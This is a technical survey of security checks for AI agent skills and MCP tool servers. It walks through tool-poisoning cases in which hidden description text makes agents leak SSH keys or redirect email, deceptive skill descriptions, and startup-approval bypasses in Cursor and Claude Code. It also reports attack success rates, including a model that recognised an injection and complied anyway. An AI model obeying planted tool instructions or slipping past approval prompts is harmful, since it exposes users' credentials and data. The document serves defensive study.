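# Checking skills and tools before an AI agent first uses them

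## What an agent loads before it starts work, and what can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads a request and specifies an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which specifies the next one, until the task is complete. Agents write software and administer computer systems, and people extend them with add-ons, as they do web browsers. Some add-ons give the agent instructions for a procedure, while others connect it to an outside service.

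Agents often depend on add-ons that their users did not write. Users install them from public catalogues, some of which have carried malicious add-ons, or receive them inside a project that somebody else set up. An admission check is any check that an add-on or a permission must pass before the agent can make plans that use it. It can take place when the agent starts, loads a new ability, connects to a service or starts a helper agent. Checking at these moments lets a person or a program examine files and settings before the agent has done anything with them. But a file's description of itself may be false, and the file may change after the check.

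### The parts of an agent

Suppose a programmer downloads the source code of a small online shop and starts a coding agent in the project's folder. The programmer didn't write any of the files in the folder, which include the shop's code, two skills named `release-notes` and `db-migrate`, and a configuration file with the command that launches a tool server that connects to the team's issue tracker.

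The program that runs the loop is the host. In the example it is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Other hosts include Cursor, a code editor, and OpenClaw, an agent that people instruct through messaging apps. The planner is the part of the agent that decides which skill or tool to use next, and it is usually the language model. The division matters for security because the host is ordinary software that follows fixed rules, while a well-worded piece of text can change what the planner decides.

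A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. Under the Agent Skills open standard, that file must contain a name, a description and instructions for a specific task. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it.

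A tool is smaller than a skill. It is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as `create_issue`. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a tool to a system call and a skill to a library routine. A skill may call several tools in sequence, and it includes conditions for starting and stopping. It also remains available after the session ends, whereas a plan usually serves only one task.

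Tools from outside the host commonly come from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how a host connects to a server and learns what it offers. Tool registration adds a tool's name, description and parameters to the list the model sees. A tool grant allows a given agent to use a given tool within set limits. The agent in the shop project might have one grant to search issues freely and another to create an issue only after asking.

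### From launch to the first plan

The host first loads its configuration. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reads its settings, looks for `.mcp.json` at the root of the project, and collects skills from the `.claude/skills/` folder in the starting directory and in every parent directory up to the root of the repository. In the example, all of this arrived with the download, so strangers wrote part of the agent's set-up. Before any of it runs, a check can read the command that will launch the server and the permissions that the project's settings grant.

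Next, the host launches the server by running the command in `.mcp.json`, which starts a process on the programmer's own machine. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* recommends this setup for tools that need direct access to the system. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks for approval before starting the server. Once the programmer approves, third-party code is running before they have given the model a task.

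The host then sends the server a `tools/list` request and registers the tools in the reply. The server's operator writes the tool descriptions, so an attacker who runs a server can hide instructions to the model in one, which researchers call tool poisoning. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude Code*, Claude Code by default shows the model only the tool names and the server's general instructions at the start, and fetches a tool's full definition when the model needs it. This saves room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once, but it also means that some of the material somebody might want to check loads only after startup. Deep Agents Code, a coding agent described in LangChain's *MCP tools*, also connects to its servers at startup and offers their tools alongside the built-in ones.

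The names and descriptions of the two skills go into the context window as well. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes an illustrative session in which the model receives about 7,850 tokens (words or fragments of words) before the user types anything. Skill descriptions account for 450 of them and MCP tool names for 120. The user's first request adds 45 tokens. None of the startup text appears on the user's screen.

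The host also has to decide which tools the agent may use. Claude Code's permission rules either allow a tool, require the host to ask the user first, or deny it. The host checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if another rule is more specific. Anthropic stresses that the host enforces these rules, so nothing the model reads can change them. A skill's `allowed-tools` field can also list tools that the model may use without asking during the turn that invokes the skill. Despite its name, the field does not restrict the skill to those tools. For skills inside a project, it takes effect only after the user accepts a dialog that marks the folder as trusted. Anthropic advises users to review these skills before accepting, since a skill can grant itself broad access.

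When the programmer types "prepare the next release", the planner compares the request with the descriptions it has and picks `release-notes`. The host then loads the full SKILL.md.

In practice, loading doesn't always follow this sequence. A server may still be connecting when the first request arrives. It can also send a new list of tools partway through a session, and Claude Code will refresh its own list to match. An edit to a SKILL.md file takes effect without a restart, and a user can add or remove a permission rule between two tool calls. A subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job, has its own startup, and the skills assigned to it load in full at launch. A check that runs only once, when the programmer opens the project, will miss much of what the agent uses later.

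### Choosing a skill from its description

When the planner makes its first plan, it has not yet loaded the instructions in either skill. Li and colleagues describe three levels of loading. At startup, the model receives only the name and description of each skill. When a request arrives, the model uses these to assess whether each skill seems relevant, and loads the full instructions only for those that do. It loads supplementary files and scripts last, as needed. When a script runs, the model receives its output but never its source code.

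The function *r* is the model's reading of a text that the skill's author wrote, and the standard includes no check that this text matches the skill's instructions. Li and colleagues write *A* for all the actions open to the agent and *D* for the actions that a skill declares. The standard does not require *D* to be complete or require a host to restrict the skill to those actions, so every installed skill can take any action in *A* that is outside *D* unless the host sets its own limits.

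In July 2026, Badhe, Chung and Tiwari measured how much an author can gain from a false description (*Agent Skill Security*, 2026). They collected 327 real skills from a public marketplace, chose 177 that overlapped closely in purpose, and wrote malicious competitors. For each of 440 user requests, a search step produced a shortlist of five skills, and a planner running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash model picked one. The planner received each skill's name, description and declared permissions, but not its workflow.

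The results cover only cases in which a malicious skill had reached the shortlist. The planner chose malicious skills that copied the description of a harmless one 9.9 percent of the time, which serves as a rough baseline. It chose skills that falsely claimed to be faster, or to work only on the user's own machine, 27.3 percent of the time (105 of 385). It chose skills with invented badges and ratings most often, at 45.6 percent (68 of 149). When descriptions ordered the planner to choose them, it did so 4.7 percent of the time.

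A malicious skill also has to get onto the shortlist, but this is easy. When the researchers had a language model tune the malicious descriptions for the search step, at least one malicious skill was among the five shortlisted for 38 to 92 percent of requests, depending on the technique.

A false description therefore misleads the agent before any code runs. In the shop project, suppose `db-migrate` is described as the approved way to prepare a release. The planner picks it, the host loads its instructions, and the agent begins to plan around them. A sandbox can't prevent this because it only confines running programs. Li and colleagues add that the instructions have the same authority as the system prompt, the text that sets the agent's basic rules, although models differ in how they resolve conflicts between a skill and the user.

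Badhe and colleagues also tested a check that runs before the planner. A language model rewrote each description in neutral terms, removed endorsements, and dropped candidates that asked for high-risk permissions without giving a reason. Attack success fell to zero for misleading descriptions and to 8.7 percent for fake recommendations, a large effect for a check that never opens the workflow. But the check and the planner used the same model, so both may miss the same attacks, and the researchers did not test descriptions written to evade the check.

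### Startup as one of five stages

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, place startup within a lifecycle of five stages:

1. Initialization: the host loads system prompts, security settings and plugins.
2. Input: the agent takes in the user's instructions and data from outside.
3. Inference: the model reasons over this material and draws on its memory.
4. Decision: the model selects tools and sets their parameters.
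5. Execution: the agent acts on other systems.

In the shop project, everything before the programmer's request is part of initialization. The scheme does not quite fit skills, because a host that loads instructions on demand loads most of a skill's text after the planner has chosen the skill.

The researchers propose three defences for initialization. Vetting uses program analysis to check each plugin for hidden code execution, credential theft and unusual network connections. Verification compares a skill's declared metadata with its code and behaviour, and ties each approved skill to a signed inventory of its components. Configuration validation checks the settings against the deployer's policy and rejects any that would grant excessive privileges. This last defence addresses a weakness in OpenClaw, whose users can switch off both signature verification and the sandbox.

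If all three succeed, the host writes a fixed record of the approved state, which Deng and colleagues call a Trusted Execution Manifest. The host then audits everything the agent does later against this record. Ideally, the record is stored in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that other software on the machine cannot alter.

Deng and colleagues did not build and measure this design, so their table of which layer stops which threat shows only intended coverage. Execution is meant to provide additional protection against credential leaks and insecure settings, but the design relies on the initialization layer alone to stop malicious plugins. They also argue that existing vetting cannot keep up with skills, which mix prose, commands and outside dependencies, and which an attacker can turn malicious through an update after they have passed vetting.

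The manifest is meant to carry the results of the startup checks into the session, which seems workable for files and permissions. It is much harder to write down in advance what a page of English instructions will lead a language model to do. Li and colleagues make a similar point about inspection in general, noting that reading a skill does not reveal every behaviour it will produce across the requests a user might make.

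### Hashes, signatures and the gap between check and use

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to construct a second file that matches. If the host stores the hash of `release-notes` on the day of review, it can recompute the hash at every load and detect any edit. To add a digital signature, the publisher signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this content.

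Neither technique detects deceptive content. An outdated version of a skill may have a known flaw and still carry a valid signature, so a host must also compare version numbers. In a small trial with 35 malicious submissions, Badhe and colleagues found that fixed rules on signatures, hashes, versions and suspicious code patterns let through about half, because a skill with a deceptive description can pass all four checks.

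Timing is the other difficulty. Security engineers distinguish the time of check, when a program examines an item, from the time of use, when it relies on that item. An attacker who can swap the item in between can get an unchecked replacement accepted. Agent skills have this gap by design, as Li and colleagues show, because the user's approval is tied to the skill's identity and not to a version of its content. The programmer could read and approve `release-notes` on Monday and, after a routine update, run a different text on Tuesday. Computing the hash when the skill loads closes the gap for the files in the folder, but not for a web page that the instructions tell the agent to fetch.

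### Four questions for any admission check

Checks on skills, tools and grants can look very different, but they can be compared by what they inspect, when they run, what record they compare against, and what happens when a check fails.

A simple example is a deny rule in Claude Code's permission settings. If the rule consists of a bare tool name, it removes that tool from the model's view. When the host assembles the list of tools, it checks each name against the settings file and leaves out any match, so the planner cannot build a plan on that tool. The rule checks only the name, so the same operation under another name would pass.

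Checks that seem alike can rely on different records. A hash comparison needs a stored value from an earlier review, and a signature check needs a public key that the host already trusts. A scanner that looks for signs of malice may have no record of the skill and must rely on the skill's contents.

When an item fails a check, the host can refuse it, ask a person, or print a warning and carry on. If the host only prints a warning, the planner gets the same text it would have got without the check. Refusing items can block harmless ones. In the trial by Badhe and colleagues, a language model that audited submissions for consistency rejected two of ten harmless skills, both poorly documented. A programmer who loses a working skill that way has a reason to switch the check off.

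## Poisoned tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol

The programmer can read the shop project's two skills before trusting the project. The descriptions of the issue tracker's tools are harder to inspect, because the host receives them only after the server has started and answered the `tools/list` request. The reply can include a description of each parameter as well as of the whole tool. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, point out that the protocol limits neither the length nor the content of a tool's description, and that agent software passes the description to the model word for word.

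### The disclosure of April 2025

In *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs showed what an attacker could do with this text. They introduced the term "tool poisoning" and described two experiments on Cursor.

For the first, they wrote a server with a tool called `add`, which took two numbers and an extra piece of text called `sidenote`. After a line about adding two numbers, the tool's description contained instructions for the model to read two files on the user's machine, copy their contents into `sidenote`, and talk about arithmetic without mentioning the files. The files were Cursor's list of MCP servers, which often contains credentials for other services, and the user's private SSH key, which can give access to remote machines. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read both files and sent their contents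 to the attacker's server.

Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed only a simplified tool name, and even the expanded view left out the key. The user had not seen the full description either, since hosts typically display a shortened version. So the user approved what looked like a call to add numbers. Confirmation is a weak check if the user can't see what the agent is about to send.

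Beurer-Kellner and Fischer recommended that hosts show users the text the model receives, pin the version of each server and its tools, and control the flow of data between servers.

### How one server can interfere with another

The last recommendation came from the second experiment. A host usually gives the model the tools of every connected server together, so a description from one server can contain instructions about a tool from another. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with a `send_email` tool and to a malicious server with another version of `add`. The description of `add` stated that `send_email` had to send every message to a certain address, supposedly for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, it sent the message to the attacker instead.

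The agent never called `add`, so a permission rule that made the host ask before each use would have had no effect. The description influenced the model as soon as the model read it. Denying the tool outright would have stopped the attack, because the host would have left it off the list. In the shop project, a server that only tells the time could redirect what the agent writes with `create_issue`, and the session's log would contain only calls to the issue tracker.

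Invariant Labs warned that an attacker could also poison a tool's description after the tool has been approved. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a later demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server alongside a trusted one for WhatsApp. The malicious server gave a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages without asking.

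The Model Context Protocol specification does address one kind of interference, in which two servers each offer a tool with the same name, such as `search`. Its page on tools advises clients (the host components that each manage a connection to a server) to tell the tools apart, for instance by putting a server identifier before the tool's name. Claude Code uses such prefixes. They prevent one tool from taking another's name, but the descriptions reach the model unchanged.

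### MCP-Scan and the pinning of descriptions

Ten days after the disclosure, Invariant Labs released a scanner for users who wanted to check their own servers. According to Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), a scan works as follows:

1. MCP-Scan searches the user's configuration files for MCP servers.
2. It connects to each server and fetches the tool descriptions.
3. It examines the descriptions with local checks and sends them, along with the tool names, to Invariant's own models, which look for malicious instructions.
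4. It looks for descriptions that refer to another server's tools.
5. It pins each tool by storing a hash, and on later runs it compares the new hash with the stored one.

The third and fourth steps don't need an earlier record, so they can catch a tool that was malicious from the start. The fifth step can only catch changes, so if the programmer pins a poisoned description that the classifier missed, that description becomes the approved version.

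Suppose the programmer scans the issue tracker's server on three days. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Day | Description of `create_issue` | What the server's code does | Hash | Result of the pin check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | "Creates an issue in the team's tracker." | Creates the issue | a41c | Stores the hash |
| Tuesday | Monday's sentence, plus an instruction to attach a settings file | Creates the issue | 77e0 | Reports a change |
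| Wednesday | Monday's sentence | Creates the issue and sends a copy to a stranger | a41c | Reports no change |

The pin detects Tuesday's edit however well the attacker has worded it, because any change to the description triggers an alert, even a corrected spelling mistake. It misses Wednesday's attack, which is in the code, because the hash covers only the description. The altered server can copy whatever the agent passes to `create_issue`. If it runs on the programmer's machine, it can also read any file its process has access to. It could also put instructions to the model in the results it returns, which the hash doesn't cover either.

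For a local server, the programmer can reduce this risk by also pinning the installed package, as Invariant Labs had advised. With a remote server, the user has no installed package to pin, and the operator can change the code at any time.

MCP-Scan, as launched, ran only when the user called it, so a description could change after one scan and reach the model before the next. It also connected to the server separately from the host, so the text it checked was not the copy the host fetched for the model. A host that checked its own copy just before registering the tools would fix both problems. Connecting to a local server also generally means starting it, so this kind of scan can run untrusted code before reading any descriptions.

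### How often models follow the instructions

Two experiments on one host could not show how widespread the weakness was. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. The researchers used language models to draft 1,348 test cases and reviewed them by hand. Each case paired an ordinary request with a poisoned tool, whose description told the model to use one of the server's legitimate tools to do something harmful. The researchers gave the model the poisoned description alongside the real ones and recorded which tool it chose and what parameters it supplied. They counted an attack as successful only if the model chose a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action.

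The study tested 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 20 settings. On average, 36.5 percent of attacks succeeded. The highest rate was 72.8 percent, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3 percent of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction rather than refused it. Attacks that altered a parameter of an action the user had requested, as in the email experiment, succeeded most often, at 46.7 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that these are harder for a model to notice because the action itself still matches the request.

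They also found that more capable models were often easier to attack. Attacks on one small model, Qwen3-8b, succeeded 14.0 percent of the time with reasoning off and 41.8 percent with it on. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark that mostly tested models from 2025, found a similar pattern, with the five most capable models carrying out the malicious instruction in over 89 percent of cases. Both studies offer the explanation that a model that follows instructions carefully will also follow the attacker's.

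That pattern no longer holds across newer models. On 22–24 July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models in 12 software set-ups, made up of 11 frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and OpenAI's plain programming interface. They connected each agent to a legitimate server and a malicious one, planted a file containing a secret, and gave the agent a harmless task. The agents' tool calls really ran, and a separate web server logged any data it received.

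Attacks succeeded in 22.9 percent of the runs that produced a verdict. The differences between models were very large:

| Model | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 of 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 of 533 | 43.7% |
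| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

The overall success figure reflects how often agents obeyed the attacker more than how often they lost data. The web server received the planted secret in 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks and a request without the secret in another 487. In most of the others, the agent made the call the attacker wanted, but to a dummy tool that sent nothing onward.

Anthropic's newest models in the test all stayed below 2 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 gave in only ten times, but in four of those cases it identified the attack as a prompt injection and made the call anyway. Newer models aren't always safer, since Mistral Large 3 did about twice as badly as Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely cause is how much each company invests in alignment, although they could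 not separate this from other differences between the models.

A model's rate also depends on the test. DeepSeek-R1 followed 70.9 percent of the attacks in *MCPTox* and 3.6 percent of those in the 2026 study. The two tests used different attacks, different software around the model, and different scoring. *MCPTox* scored only the model's choice of tool, while the 2026 study required the agent to dispatch the call.

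A third comparison, *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), covers a variant of the protocol for web pages. It compared an older group of models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with a newer group (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The newer group did better in three of the five conditions where the attack relied on the wording of a description, and the same in the other two. Attacks that exploited the protocol itself still succeeded 94 to 100 percent of the time. Better models seem to help against persuasive text, but much less against weaknesses in the surrounding system.

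A recent Claude model would make a poisoned description much less likely to work against the programmer in the shop project. This protection disappears if the programmer switches to a weaker model. Even a success rate of 1.5 percent could be worthwhile for an attacker whose server thousands of people install. The 45 scenarios were also fixed in advance, so an attacker who tuned the wording to one model might succeed more often.

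The frameworks themselves added almost no protection. Nine of the 12 set-ups had attack success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no code in any of them that was meant to check tool descriptions or compare them between fetches. Pydantic AI gave some protection by accident, because it doesn't let two tools share a name. This blocked 250 runs and lowered its rate to 16.6 percent.

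The researchers also tried a scanner that searched descriptions for suspicious patterns. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and 7.2 percent of 125 harmless descriptions.

### When the tool list changes during a session

In all these tests, the descriptions were already poisoned when the model first read them. A server can also change its tools after the user has approved it, and the specification allows this. The current revision, dated 28 July 2026, sets out what clients and servers must, should and may do, and most of its rules on changing tool lists use "should" or "may".

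A server must answer `tools/list` with the tools it currently offers. That set may change over time, and when it does, the server should notify the clients that have asked for notices. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a client asks by opening a stream and setting the optional field `toolsListChanged` to true, and a server must not send notices that the client hasn't requested. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds that each list must come with a `ttlMs` value, an estimate in milliseconds of how long it will stay fresh, so that clients can reuse a stored copy.

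Under the Model Context Protocol, clients must treat a tool's annotations, which describe its behavior, as untrusted unless the server is trusted. They should also show users a tool's inputs before calling it, which would have exposed the SSH key in Cursor's dialog. But the protocol's rules on tools do not require clients to fetch the tool list again after a notice that it has changed, compare the new descriptions with the old ones, or ask the user to approve a change.

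A change notice is a poor security measure because it comes from the server, and a malicious server can edit a description without sending one. To detect edits, a host has to compare the descriptions with the previous versions every time it fetches the tool list.

Today's hosts do not appear to ask for approval again when a server's tools change. Claude Code refreshes the tool list automatically. Anthropic presents this as a convenience that saves the user from reconnecting and mentions no new approval. Claude Code does request approval for a server in `.mcp.json`, but that approval comes earlier and applies to the server. The code editor Zed works similarly. *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, the change that introduced the feature, reloads a server's tools when the server sends notice of a change, with no approval step.

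Cursor's command-line version may be slower to pick up changes. A user on Cursor's forum reported that it ignored change notices until the session restarted. This would delay a poisoned update, though only by accident. Nobody in the thread mentions whether Cursor asks for approval after the restart.

The evidence on these products is partial, but it is consistent with findings elsewhere. The NSA observed in May 2026 that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities or data access without anyone's approval. Lasting approvals were also a weakness in Cursor, where a 2025 flaw called MCPoison let an attacker replace the launch command of a server the user had already approved.

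### Who should be responsible for the check

The protocol's documentation makes the people who build with it responsible for security. In a passage that the NSA quotes, it states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." This view is reasonable because the host decides which descriptions reach the model and what the user sees. The host can store a hash of every description without the server's cooperation, and no server can verify that the host has done so. Requiring servers to supply hashes or signatures would not stop a malicious operator, who could sign a poisoned description too.

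Some companies have added protections to their products. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that Google Cloud combines its remote MCP servers with access controls, audit logs and a filter meant to reduce tool poisoning, and that GitHub lets organisations switch off MCP for their Copilot users.

The case for a rule in the protocol rests largely on how little developers have done without one. In 2025 Invariant Labs called for changes to the protocol, servers and clients. More than a year later, Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions in any of the 12 set-ups they tested. They sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all of them. The security policy of one framework, Haystack, excludes attacks through unfiltered outside input and leaves the filtering to application developers. The NSA concludes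 that MCP's security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees."

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, attribute changes after approval to a gap in the standard. MCP does not require servers to prove their identity or clients to verify that content is intact, so clients trust a server based on its address or its location on disk. They recommend signed manifests, and the NSA recommends signing sensitive messages. Signed tool definitions would help when someone other than the operator has altered a description.

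A narrower rule looks more promising. The specification could require clients to store each approved tool definition, including the parameter descriptions, and to withhold any tool whose definition has changed until a user or a policy accepts it. The specification already requires clients to reject tools for a much smaller problem. Clients that connect over HTTP must drop any tool with malformed markings for the parameters to be copied into web request headers. The new rule would not catch descriptions that were malicious when first approved, or code that changed behind an unchanged description. The four drafts that a Model Context Protocol interest group lists as under discussion deal with preflight checks, annotations and model preferences, and none is a rule on hashes or signatures.

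The main drawback would be more interruptions. Legitimate servers change their tools for ordinary reasons, and the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Python library includes an example of a running server adding a reporting tool. A contributor to the Cursor thread describes servers that offer only a login tool until the user has signed in, and others that start with one tool and load the rest on demand to save room in the context window. If the host prompted users about every addition, they might soon approve new tools without reading the prompts. Exempting new tools would reduce interruptions but also let an attacker add a tool whose description redirects an old one, as `add` did with `send_email`.

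## Approval prompts at startup in Cursor and Claude Code

The host has to run the launch command in the shop project's `.mcp.json` before the issue tracker's server can send any tool descriptions. The main safeguard at this point is an approval prompt. Some hosts show one for each server, and many show a workspace trust prompt, where the user decides whether to trust the whole folder.

From July 2025, security researchers found several ways for a project to run code on a user's machine despite these prompts. Some hosts kept using an earlier approval after the project had changed, or ran the project's code before the user had answered. Others allowed approval to be set in the project's own files, or showed a prompt that left out information the user needed.

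### An approval tied to a server's name

Cursor used to ask about each of a project's servers only once. A server's entry in the configuration file consists of a name, a command and the command's arguments. Researchers at the security company Check Point changed a server after its approval and found that Cursor tied the user's approval to the name alone. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes this flaw, which the researchers called MCPoison. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.)

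Their demonstration had four steps:

1. The attacker adds a server with a harmless command to a shared project.
2. The user opens the project, sees the prompt and approves the server.
3. The attacker replaces the command with one that gives remote access to the user's machine, and keeps the name.
4. The user updates their copy of the project or reopens Cursor, which runs the new command without asking.

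Cursor then ran the command again every time the user opened the project. The attacker needed permission to edit the shared project, which a colleague's stolen account would have provided.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Cursor did not mention the flaw in the release notes. Check Point's tests showed that Cursor now waits for the user's approval before applying any change to a server's configuration, even an added space.

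To prevent attacks like MCPoison, a host should bind an approval to the content the user approved, much as a pin does for a tool description. But Cursor 1.3 binds approval only to the configuration, so an attacker could still change a script that the approved command runs.

Other hosts have had a similar weakness with whole folders. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Google's Gemini CLI can keep trusting a folder after its configuration has changed. Developers change most projects many times a day, so a host can't reasonably ask for approval after every edit. Mindgard recommends asking again only after a change to configuration that can execute code. That seems a sensible compromise, since such files change much less often than the rest of a project.

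### Commands and connections before the user answers

In Claude Code, the problem was partly timing. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that Check Point reported to Anthropic during 2025. All three involved `.claude/settings.json`, a project file that lets a team share its settings. Anyone who can add changes to the project can edit it.

The first flaw concerned hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. The researchers wrote a hook that opened the calculator app. When they started Claude Code, they saw a dialog stating that it might execute files "with your permission". They accepted, and the calculator opened at once. They had expected a second prompt, because Claude Code normally requires approval before it runs a shell command. Anthropic responded with a dialog that gave a fuller warning.

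The new dialog also made clear that commands in `.mcp.json` might run, so the researchers looked for a way to start a server without the user's consent. Claude Code's documentation described two settings that approve a project's servers in advance, one for all servers and one for servers named in a list. Both worked when placed in the project's own settings file. When the researchers started Claude Code with these settings in place, their command ran immediately and the calculator opened on top of the unanswered dialog. This flaw is CVE-2025-59536.

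The third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, could expose a user's API key without running a command. This secret key gives access to an Anthropic account and its billing. A project could set the web address to which Claude Code sends its requests to the model. The researchers set this address to a program on their own machine to watch the traffic. Before they had answered the trust dialog, the program received several requests, each containing their full API key. A malicious project could therefore have collected the key of anyone who started Claude Code in its folder, even if they then refused the dialog.

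A stolen key could also expose a whole team, because keys in the same Anthropic workspace share access to its stored files. Anthropic did not allow direct downloads of user-uploaded files, but the researchers got around this by asking Claude to make a copy, which they could download.

Anthropic fixed the three flaws separately:

| Flaw | Order of events before the fix | Order of events after the fix | Reported | Fixed | Advisory |
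|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | Dialog appears with a vague warning; user accepts; hook runs | Dialog appears with a fuller warning; user accepts; hook runs | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Server's command runs; user answers the dialog | User approves; server's command runs | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Requests containing the API key leave; user answers the dialog | User accepts; requests leave | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 |

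Check Point published its full account on 25 February 2026, after all the fixes. The second and third flaws both broke the rule that, until the user approves, nothing from the project should run and the host should not connect to anything. The rule covers connections because the host itself sent the API key, so a sandbox around the project's commands would not have prevented that.

Check Point's attacks were demonstrations, but criminals have used the same kind of file. According to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, a worm called Miasma planted the same malware in seven kinds of configuration file that can run commands automatically. They included files for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, the code editor VS Code and three package managers.

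The rule about timing is harder to follow than it sounds, because hosts run ordinary programs at startup that also read the project's files. Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, describes an example with Git, which most developers use to track changes to their code. A project's Git configuration can name a command for Git to run when it looks for changed files. Coding agents call Git at startup to check the current branch and what has changed. Git then runs the project's command outside the agent's sandbox, and the user sees no prompt.

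In September 2026, Manifold Security published eight flaws of this kind in seven coding agents. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the command ran before the user had accepted the trust prompt. In Qwen Code, it ran before the user had logged in. Four of the eight flaws were still unpatched at publication, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). Heaton particularly warns against using an agent on a project received as a zip file or shared folder.

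In *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, paddo (2026) notes that VS Code fixed this class of flaw in 2021. Sonar found it in Claude Code in April 2026. Anthropic fixed it, but it returned in June, and a second way to exploit it was still open on 1 September. A developer can reintroduce the flaw by adding a call to Git, without changing the trust prompt, so a host needs a test that covers every program it launches at startup.

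Cursor's command-line agent had a similar flaw in a feature that gives the agent a separate working copy of the project. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that a downloaded project could run any command before the trust question appeared, even with the sandbox switched on. Manifold reported the flaw to Cursor on 20 July 2026, and Cursor corrected the timing three days later. Cursor then closed the report as "informative", meaning it saw no security impact, and issued no advisory. Users who had put off updating had little reason to hurry until Manifold published its findings on 10 August.

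### Projects that approve their own servers

CVE-2025-59536 was caused partly by timing and partly by the project's own settings file, which supplied the approval. Anthropic's fix made the server wait for the trust dialog but left the two advance-approval settings in place. *TrustFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI on 7 May 2026, describes an attack on Claude Code 2.1.129 that uses these settings. It needs only two small files, one to define a server and the other to approve it.

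Suppose the shop project contained both files. The programmer starts Claude Code, sees the workspace trust prompt and presses Enter. Normally Claude Code would ask separately about the server, but the project's settings already mark it as approved. The server starts with all the privileges of the programmer's account, outside any sandbox. It can read SSH keys, cloud credentials and the source code of other projects before the programmer types a request. A permission rule that denies the server's tools would not prevent this, because the server can do the harm as soon as it starts, without the model calling a tool.

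A third setting lets a project approve particular tool calls in advance. It is slightly less direct because the tool runs only if the model calls it, but the user again sees no further prompt.

Anthropic had already recognised that other project settings can be dangerous. Claude Code ignores several powerful options when a project file sets them, including one that automatically approves its built-in tools. If a project tries to switch off all permission prompts, Claude Code shows a separate red warning with "No, exit" as the default answer. Adversa AI argues that the server settings are more dangerous than these options because they start programs written by the project's author without the model deciding to run them.

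Anthropic had also patched related flaws one at a time. One of them, CVE-2026-33068, let a project's settings skip the trust dialog until version 2.1.53 fixed it in March 2026. Accounts of the API key fix differ. Donenfeld and Vanunu write that Claude Code now waits for consent before it sends any requests. Adversa AI lists a stronger fix in version 2.0.65, which stops a project from setting the address where requests are sent. If Claude Code only waited for consent, a user who accepted the dialog would still send their key to whatever address the project chose.

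A file that needs approval must not be able to grant that approval. The other fixes only partly enforced this rule, and TrustFall breaks it. The host should take approvals only from a place that the project can't write to. Adversa AI recommends the user's personal settings, which are outside the project folder, or managed settings, which an administrator can install for a whole company. Managed settings override all others in Claude Code, so a programmer could use them to block project servers or allow only a few by name.

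Claude Code also has a "local" settings file, meant for one developer's preferences, but it is stored in the project folder, so a downloaded project can include one. This file overrides the shared project settings, so a ban that covered only the shared file would achieve little.

Adversa's proposal would mainly inconvenience teams that use project settings to give every member the same servers. Each member would have to approve those servers once in their own settings. That seems minor compared with the risk of letting any downloaded project approve its own servers.

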